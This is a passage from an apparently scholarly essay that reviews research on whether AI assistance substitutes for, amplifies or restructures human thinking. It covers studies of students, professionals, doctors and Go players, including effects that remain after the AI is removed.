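| AI alone | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| People with AI advice | 91.2 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was right (points) | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was wrong (points) | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

In the first three rows, people with the AI's advice beat both people alone and the AI alone on every task. The last two rows show that they did so largely by following the AI. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. They achieved between 21 and 38 per cent of the improvement they could have made by following the AI only when it was right. This is mostly substitution, and it helped because the AI was usually right.

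Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast with ChatBench as evidence that conversation matters. They may be right, because a person who can reply can ask for the missing step or point out a mistake. But the AI in the 2021 data was wrong on all 23 of those questions, whereas the "unsolvable" ChatBench questions were ones the model usually got wrong. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to sort the ChatBench conversations by the answers the model gave each person.

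### A new way of thinking or skill with a tool

Riedl and Weidmann's highest estimate of the correlation between solo and collaborative ability is 0.64. Even at that value, solo ability accounts for only about 41 per cent (0.64 squared) of the variation in how well people work with AI.

Working well with AI may depend partly on perspective-taking, which psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and intends. In one study, a language model rated people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of it, such as asking the AI whether it could be wrong or mentioning that one was a beginner in physics. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not clearly better alone. The evidence for that difference is weak, because its plausible range starts barely above zero, but it was stronger with a narrower rating that ignored greetings and thanks. People also got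 better replies from the AI on questions where they showed more perspective-taking than they usually did, so the link isn't just that some people are better at everything.

Riedl and Weidmann contrast using AI with using a notebook. Notebook users need to know the limits of their own memory, but they don't have to consider what the notebook knows. If success with AI depends on thinking about what the AI knows, that gives the partner view some support. But operators of complicated tools also learn to anticipate how those tools will behave, without calling them partners. A photographer, for example, knows that a camera's light meter will misjudge a snowy field and corrects for it.

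The messages themselves seem less sociable. People who pasted in the question unchanged tended to get better replies than people who rewrote it. Longer exchanges tended to have worse replies, though bad replies may have made the exchanges longer. Riedl and Weidmann scored each reply by how much it would help someone answer the full question, which favoured people who handed over the whole problem. Someone who solved most of a physics problem and asked only for a formula would probably have got a low score.

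They also tested whether some people did unusually well with AI on questions of a certain difficulty, and found no effect large enough to detect. One interpretation they offer is that people adapt to the AI but it doesn't adapt to them. If so, working with these models lacked the mutual responsiveness that Bratman requires of cooperation. But the missing effect is weak evidence for this, since a good tutor, who does adapt to students, might not produce one either.

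Practice at solving problems alone doesn't fully teach people to solve them with AI. By the earlier test of what people must learn and how they fail, this separate ability suggests some restructuring of how they think. But it could still be only skill at operating the AI, and Riedl and Weidmann didn't trace which steps of each problem people still did themselves.

Workers' skill may still matter when AI systems do whole tasks. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that, on professional tasks, the most skilled quarter of workers beat an AI agent working alone in 74 per cent of comparisons, while the least skilled quarter did so in only 27 per cent. Workers who clarified the goal tended to score higher, but those who sent more messages did not. However, the researchers estimated skill from the same results, so some of the difference between the groups comes from how they were sorted.

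### From gathering to checking

Other studies look more directly at what people do while they work with AI. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI, and the workers reported a shift from gathering information to verifying it. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves, or in their ability to judge its output, reported more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that frequent users reported less mental effort.

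Moving from gathering to verifying is restructuring almost by definition, since people replace one operation with another. But the survey relies on self-reports. An analyst who says "I mostly verify now" might trace every figure to its source, or might skim the draft and decide it looks fine, which is closer to substitution. The link with confidence could also run in either direction, because people who examine AI's answers critically find more mistakes and may then trust it less.

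Akgun and Toker's survey of 891 students in the United States and Türkiye suggests that how people organise the work matters more than how much experience they have with AI. Experience was linked to critical thinking only indirectly. Students with more experience were more likely to divide the work with the AI and rework its output, and those habits were linked to critical thinking. But the measure of critical thinking is weak. It was a single yes-or-no question about whether the student had ever reflected on the work, with judging the quality of the AI's output as an example. Students who rework the output will nearly always say yes, so the finding is partly circular.

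Surveys disagree on whether heavy AI users think more or less critically. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) found that among 421 Chinese undergraduates, those who used AI more rated their own analytical skills higher. In Gerlich's survey of 666 people, frequent users had lower critical-thinking scores. Neither survey can show how AI affected anyone's thinking, because confident students may use AI more, and so may people who dislike hard thinking.

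In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned students to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a questionnaire about their effort, attention, depth of processing and use of strategy. The ChatGPT group reported less engagement on average, and the difference was statistically significant. But people tend to report less effort when a tool does part of the work, and the questionnaire can't show which parts of the writing the students skipped.

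### Writing essays with help

The phrase "metacognitive laziness" comes from Fan and colleagues' experiment comparing ChatGPT with a human writing expert and other kinds of help. Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, for instance by noticing that a paragraph doesn't answer the question. Yan and colleagues report that students who used ChatGPT showed markedly fewer signs of metacognition during the task than students who worked with the human expert.

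*When AI performs, what remains?* says that ChatGPT improved students' essay scores, while Yan and colleagues describe the essays as comparable in quality to those of the students who had help from an expert. Both could be true if the expert's advice also improved scores. Either way, students with ChatGPT didn't gain significantly more knowledge than the others.

Students using ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less and showed no extra gain in knowledge. This looks like partial substitution, in which ChatGPT takes over some of the control of the work as well as some of the wording. "Laziness" may be an unfair word for it, since clear and specific advice leaves a student less to monitor, although students advised by the human expert kept monitoring. If a chatbot acted as a partner in the way a person does, students should have behaved similarly with both. With only 117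 students in four groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in learning.

Kosmyna and seven colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to record the electrical activity of 54 people's brains while they wrote essays in three sessions. Connectivity, which is roughly how closely the signals from different places vary together, was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used a language model. The language model group also had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written.

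The search engine came out in the middle, which fits the idea that tools and partners differ by degree. *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (Singh, Guan and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. A novice programmer who searches the web has to understand each source, apply it to the problem, combine ideas from several pages and judge which solution is best. With a language model, the same novice may skip remembering, applying and analysing, and sometimes evaluating too. This is a plausible account of what people leave out, but it is an illustrative example, not a record of what programmers did.

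In a fourth session, Kosmyna's team swapped the conditions. People who had used the language model now wrote without it, and people who had written without tools now used the model. The first group showed reduced brain connectivity, which the team called a sign of under-engagement. But only 18 people completed this session, and the first group had missed three sessions of practice at writing unaided. That lack of practice could explain the result just as well as a lingering effect of AI.

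In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to the original study's small sample and its methods for analyzing brain signals. They also found inconsistencies in how the study reports its results, and too little detail for others to reproduce the analyses.

Even if the measurements are sound, they don't distinguish substitution from restructuring. Neither someone who pastes in an essay nor someone who carefully edits one is composing sentences, so both might show weaker connectivity than someone who writes every word. The findings fit pure amplification less well, because people who did the same mental work with better results should show much the same activity.

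### Accepting wrong answers

A common theory in psychology divides thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose adding AI as System 3, which they call "not merely a tool that supports cognition but an active participant". They also distinguish offloading, in which people still reason for themselves, from *cognitive surrender*, in which they adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement.

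Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

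| Correct answers (%) | No AI | AI gives right answer | AI gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 80 per cent of the time. The second figure exaggerates how much they deferred to the AI, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent when the AI was wrong is better evidence, but that average includes the times when people didn't open the chat and so couldn't be misled. If all of the fall came from the 53 per cent of the time when they did, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about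 27 points in those cases.

People with AI were also more confident than those without it (77 per cent versus 65 per cent on average), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants got 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent among the others. So people can scrutinise AI's answers more when they have a reason to, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. These participants were more accurate than the others with both right and wrong advice, so the quality of the advice still mattered almost as much. Their accuracy was 36 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, compared with 38 points for the others.

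In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI can protect people from the effects of time pressure, but the evidence is mixed. With accurate AI, frequent users lost about 9 points under the time limit, while people who rarely or never used it lost about 17. But people chose for themselves how often to use the AI. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with accurate AI.

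Of the studies here, these experiments are the clearest evidence of substitution, but they are much weaker evidence that AI is an active participant in thinking. A wrong answer printed at the back of a textbook would lower pupils' scores in the same way, even though a textbook takes no part in their reasoning. Shaw and Nave's theory also allows for people who check an answer and then adopt it, or who use AI to reconsider their first intuition. But the experiments mainly recorded people's answers, their confidence and whether they opened the chat, so someone who checked the AI's reasoning and found it convincing would look the same as someone who didn't check at all.

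The problems were also unusually likely to mislead people, and the AI was wrong far more often than a current model would be on such simple puzzles. It is therefore unclear how often people surrender their judgment to AI in everyday work. The habit would do most harm where models still make plausible mistakes, such as leaving a lawsuit out of a report.

### New ideas and the work of testing them

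AI can also change which ideas people consider. Doshi and Hauser gave some writers AI-generated ideas for short stories. According to Akgun and Toker, the individual stories became more creative but also moved closer to the AI's suggestions, so the stories as a group became less varied. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a later experiment in which writers who were rewarded for originality copied fewer suggestions word for word and produced more varied texts, though these were still less varied than texts written without AI.

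This fits the view that AI changes how people think, because the writers seem to have started from a different set of possibilities. But researchers can't tell from a finished story whether the writer dropped an idea of their own or never had one.

Bienefeld and colleagues found a different pattern in intensive-care teams that had access to an AI diagnostic agent. According to Akgun and Toker, teams that used the AI as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and their members spoke up more often, but only in teams that were already performing well. That limit fits amplification, while the change in how members talked to one another looks more like restructuring. The two can evidently happen together, at least in a group.

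In science, AI may also move the bottleneck from having ideas to checking them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

AI can shift a bottleneck without changing how anyone thinks. Suppose a laboratory has five ideas a week and can test five. If AI doubles the number of ideas but testing capacity stays the same, 50 untested ideas will have piled up after ten weeks, even if every scientist reasons as before. In that case, AI would have amplified one stage of the work. It would have restructured the work if the scientists responded by spending their time differently, for instance by working out which five of the ten ideas to test. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to observe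 how a laboratory decides what to test next, preferably both before and after it starts using AI.

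## What remains when AI is taken away

An analyst who writes better reports with a language model may be better, worse or no different at the job when the model is down. Hutchins expected people to lose the skills that a tool displaces, but had no measurements. Researchers have since begun to test people after taking AI away, which measures effects *of* AI rather than effects *with* it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 adults worked through 15 fraction problems, from 5/6 − 1/3 up to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without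 warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer cost them money.

The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, the American college admission test. The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

| | Solved after using AI (%) | Solved by control group (%) | Skipped after using AI (%) | Skipped by control group (%) |
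|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably much too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying three answers. The test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If all of these people had been kept and had solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that selection alone could have produced the gap.

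Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in their second experiment, with 667 new participants. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded people based only on these problems and the attention check. They excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12 and 13 per cent. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of a problem per person, but it was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not. In the reading experiment, which also had a pretest, both differences were significant, though only 168 people remained in the analysis.

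People who asked for answers did worst. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers directly. They solved 65 per cent of the last three problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Those who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89 per cent.

This last figure is a reason to be careful with the other two. People who ignored the AI worked alone, as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably better at fractions or more interested in them to begin with. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it couldn't show much about who would cope with hard ones. People who asked for answers may therefore also have differed from the rest from the start. Liu and colleagues say that this part of their evidence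 is not necessarily causal.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary effort feel slower and harder, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out that they could have solved it. But some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. The control group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but theirs held three solutions they had already seen, and losing that is much less irritating than losing a system that supplies every answer. Irritation might be gone by the next morning. Liu and colleagues can't tell how long the effect lasts, because they tested everyone immediately after a session of about 15 minutes.

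### Hints, answers and time spent alone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a chatbot in real mathematics lessons. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and a third had no AI.

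According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a test they took alone. Students who used a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test than those without AI.

The hints prevented the harm, but the students who more than doubled their practice scores learned no more than those who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the three groups wrongly. The students may have been misled too, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

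Adults learning something new can have the same problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI scored lower on average on a later quiz. Within the AI group, developers who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug their code scored far lower. The developers chose how to use the AI, as Liu's participants did.

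Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence that choice by deducting points for help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could press a button that revealed where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

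Later accuracy was almost the same in all three groups. But people who'd had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had none and 87 for those who'd had expensive help. Every group improved in the number of objects placed correctly per minute. The group with cheap help improved least, though that difference was too uncertain to rely on.

Wu and colleagues also estimated each person's underlying ability before and after, from accuracy and speed together. In their model, a person's later ability is *θ*₃ = *θ*₁ + *δ*, where *θ*₁ is the ability they started with and *δ* is the change. The expected change depends on how good they were at first and on *S*, the share of time they spent on each puzzle before asking for help:

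*δ* = *α*₀ + *α*₁*θ*₁ + *α*₂*S*

A positive *α*₂ means that people who worked alone for longer improved more. The estimate was 0.125, with a plausible range from 0.002 to 0.246. For an average person, one extra minute alone out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5 per cent better accuracy later and 2.5 per cent faster answers. The number of times people asked for help made no difference once the researchers controlled for initial ability. So two people who each ask for help four times may learn different amounts if one thinks for a minute first and the other asks at once. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to think first, and the people who did so may have been those who liked puzzles.

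### When some of the gain lasts

Other researchers have taken AI away and found no harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. Participants had to study several documents, work out the cause and write a reply. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores a great deal, especially among people with less education. The more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher without AI, but only 0.14 higher with it.

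Everyone then answered questions about the case without the assistant. People with less education who'd had AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who hadn't. For the more educated, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People who'd had AI didn't do worse in either group.

But the questions were about the case they had just worked on. The whole gain came from the main question, which asked for the root cause of the problem, and the assistant had often already told them the answer. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the effect "carry over" rather than learning. The gain is good evidence that people took in some of what they read, even though 64 per cent of those who used the assistant pasted its text straight into their reply. It doesn't show that they could diagnose another company. Among people who had asked for a lot of help, those who spent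 a long time on the task did much better on the later questions than those who finished quickly, although both groups had written equally good replies.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. All of them could read and search the web, and a random half could also use AI, mostly GPT-4o. In a test without AI straight afterwards, students who'd had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

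Some of the immediate gain may not be learning. Students who'd had AI admitted to breaking the rules in the immediate test more often than those who hadn't, and excluding everyone who admitted it cut the gain by almost half. Nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy.

These students did better after using AI, and Liu's participants did worse. One likely reason is that they had different kinds of things to learn. To learn how gene editing works, students need a clear explanation, which a chatbot can provide. They also had a fixed amount of time, and with AI they spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. People get better at fractions through practice, which they miss when a chatbot gives them the answer. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study needed both explanations and practice, which may be why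 those who asked for explanations did well and those who handed over the coding did not.

Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments on AI and test scores and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29), so harm is not the usual result. They point out that many researchers in this field test systems designed for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot for homework.

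### Months and years of use

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied ordinary homework over a much longer period. They followed 26,811 students in one county in central China for up to 30 months, using homework records, monthly exams and the entrance exams for high school and college. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported whether they used AI and when they had started. About 80 per cent said they used it.

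Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were up 18 per cent, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their monthly exam scores were down 20 per cent compared with students who never used AI. Scores on the entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 per cent, but only after about two years of use. Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the four-fifths of users who finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI. Users who spent as long on their homework as everybody else lost little.

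That last result agrees with the puzzle study, and the slow decline fits the idea that students who skip this month's exercises are less prepared for next month's lessons. But the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that, without it, the exam scores of users and non-users would have risen and fallen together. A fifteen-year-old who has lost interest in school may both start using AI and do worse in exams, and would look in the data like someone harmed by AI. The losses are also very large for education research, even after allowing for how the researchers scaled the scores, which gives reason to suspect that AI does not account for all of them.

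Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, partly avoid this difficulty by comparing kinds of problem instead of kinds of student. Both work for the publisher McGraw Hill and used data from its mathematics program ALEKS. A student can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that involves drawing on an interactive graph. Boredom should make students hurry through both kinds, but AI use should speed up mostly the word problems. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students, and didn't change detectably among ten-year-olds. They conclude that students also learned less.

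The evidence from workplaces is more mixed. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practising patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who'd had it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who'd had it did no better on average, but more of them did either badly or well, perhaps because some had learned from the AI and others had let it do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers at a call centre who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.

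Yao's own data cover eight years and 10,419 people who practise on Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Yao couldn't see who used AI and instead looked for traces of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, most users with stronger traces improved by about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. Yao found no such pattern among people who had reached a major international contest that bans AI. Among the contestants who had started in the AI era, a larger shift towards these traces went with higher team scores at the contest.

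Yao's explanation is that people who let AI replace their practice don't get through the qualifying rounds, so those who remain are the ones who learned from AI. That may be right, but a programmer who solves more problems on the first attempt may also just be getting better at programming, which would help in a contest whether or not AI contributed.

### Losing a skill or never learning it

Most of these people were still learning what they were tested on. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who are still forming a skill from people who already have it. It treats each skill separately, so an experienced programmer who opens an unfamiliar library is a learner again. When learners score lower after using AI than others who practised without it, they may have learned less, or nothing, rather than lost any skill. Trattner likewise points out that comparisons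 between groups can't by themselves show that anyone got worse.

Researchers can only measure a loss of skill in people who already had it. The best-known case is colonoscopy. Yao and Trattner both cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at several centres that had introduced an AI system to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent in colonoscopies they did without the AI.

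The study was observational, and Trattner notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed. The patients may have been healthier, for example, or the doctors busier. If the AI did cause the drop, though, then something nobody calls a partner changed how the doctors performed. The detector only points out suspicious spots, and doesn't discuss the case or suggest what the doctor should look for. Trattner also mentions research by Casner and colleagues on airline pilots, whose navigation and recall of procedures got worse from lack of practice in automated cockpits. So a lasting change in a person, even a harmful one, isn't evidence that the thing they used took part in their thinking.

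### When a lower score is restructuring

A low score without AI shows that people can do less, but not that they think differently. One of Liu's problems was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, which equals 5/16. Someone who has forgotten how to subtract fractions might subtract the tops and bottoms separately, get 6/6, and answer 5/6. Suppose people who had used AI made this mistake more often than the control group but otherwise followed the same steps. They would have lost a skill or failed to learn it, but their thinking wouldn't have been restructured, because they would be using the same method and making more mistakes, as anyone does who is out of practice.

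Now suppose that people spend a month with a model that begins every solution with a rough estimate, and they keep estimating when they work alone. They see that 7/8 − 1/2 is less than a half, so 5/6 can't be right, a mistake they used to miss. Adding this step would be restructuring, even if their scores stayed the same because the estimates took up time.

Lasting restructuring can also be unwelcome. An analyst who has spent two years correcting a model's drafts may be unable to start a report without the model, and may quickly write a bad draft just to have something to correct. The analyst may know accounts as well as ever, and the report may turn out fine, but the analyst now works in a different order and can no longer start from the figures.

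To show any of this, researchers would have to find a strategy or concept that people picked up from working with AI and then used without it, on new problems and without a reminder. They would also have to show that people who practised without AI picked it up less often, because practice teaches strategies too. Wu and colleagues' puzzles would have suited such a test. Some of the objects carried small marks linked to particular positions, which an observant person could learn to use as a shortcut. But they report only accuracy and speed, which can't distinguish people who discovered the shortcut from people who got quicker at working through the clues.

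The other experiments have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues counted solved and skipped problems, Bastani and colleagues compared scores, and Kosmyna's brain recordings can't be used to distinguish restructuring from substitution. The skipped problems are slightly better evidence of restructuring, because a lasting habit of stopping sooner would be a change in cognitive governance, but three problems in one afternoon can't establish a habit. Contractor and Reyes found that, a week after using AI, students wrote unaided essays that made better use of evidence and examples. The students may have learned a better way to argue or just known more facts to include.

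### What Go players learned

The best evidence that people can learn a new way of thinking from AI, and keep it, comes from the board game Go. Professionals began studying with programs much stronger than themselves soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, but they still have to play their matches without AI. Every move is recorded, so researchers can study their style of play as well as its quality.

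In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gives a 51 per cent chance of winning when KataGo's gives 54 scores 97. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found an improvement in a separate analysis of 750,990 moves.

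After 2016, players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. That move should come later as past games accumulate, but it came earlier. New moves had tended to be worse than familiar ones, and most of that disadvantage disappeared.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had done all this by memorising what the programs played, in which case their own thinking need not have changed much. The 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had improved too. Players also improved on moves made just after an opponent did something KataGo wouldn't have done, and on moves later in the opening. By move 21, almost every game has reached a position that has never occurred before, so nobody could have memorised the right reply.

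These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they rule it out less firmly than they seem to. A position can be new as a whole and still contain a familiar pattern in one corner, which a player could recall from study. A player may also have memorised a move from another program that KataGo ranks second. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players learn from AI mostly in that part. If players had gained a better general understanding of Go, it would probably help them in the middle of the game as well.

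Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the corner patterns themselves in *The dual edges of AI*. Go players worked out these patterns, called *joseki*, over centuries, and regard them as leaving both sides equally well placed. The researchers examined the first eight moves in each corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. After the first strong program became publicly available in February 2017, the old favourites quickly went out of use. The new most popular pattern had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from between 8 and 13 per cent to as much as 37 per cent.

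This comes closer to restructuring than anything in the classroom experiments. Professionals gave up long-held ideas about what counts as a fair exchange, took up new ones and used them in matches with no program to consult. They also spent less of their thinking time on the standard patterns and more on later stages of the game that they couldn't prepare. The best players changed most. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs rate moves without explaining them, so a player must already know a lot to work out why a move is good.

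A sceptic could answer that professionals have always memorised corner patterns and now memorise different ones, so they know new things but think the same way. The change in how they use their time counts only partly against this, because players move quickly through any pattern they know well. Researchers could test this by asking professionals to explain their choices in unfamiliar positions and comparing their reasons with those in commentaries published before 2016. If players now weigh different considerations, and not just different moves, the sceptic would be wrong.

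The programs that caused this change don't converse, give reasons or know what a player is trying to learn. Earlier machines had a similar but milder effect on chess players. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao explains that the computer replaced an opponent and left the player to do the thinking.

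Some amateurs use the programs during games. Collins (2026), in *We will happily disempower ourselves*, quotes Ashe Vazquez Nuñez's account of students at a Go school who did so secretly. Few were after prizes or titles. They set out to play normally, got stuck on a difficult move and glanced at a second screen where the program was already running. Vazquez Nuñez attributes most of this to "idle curiosity and laziness". The students looked up moves they would otherwise have had to find themselves, whereas a professional who studies a program's move the evening before a match still has to find the next one alone. This is one person's account, and it includes no measurements of how the students played afterwards.
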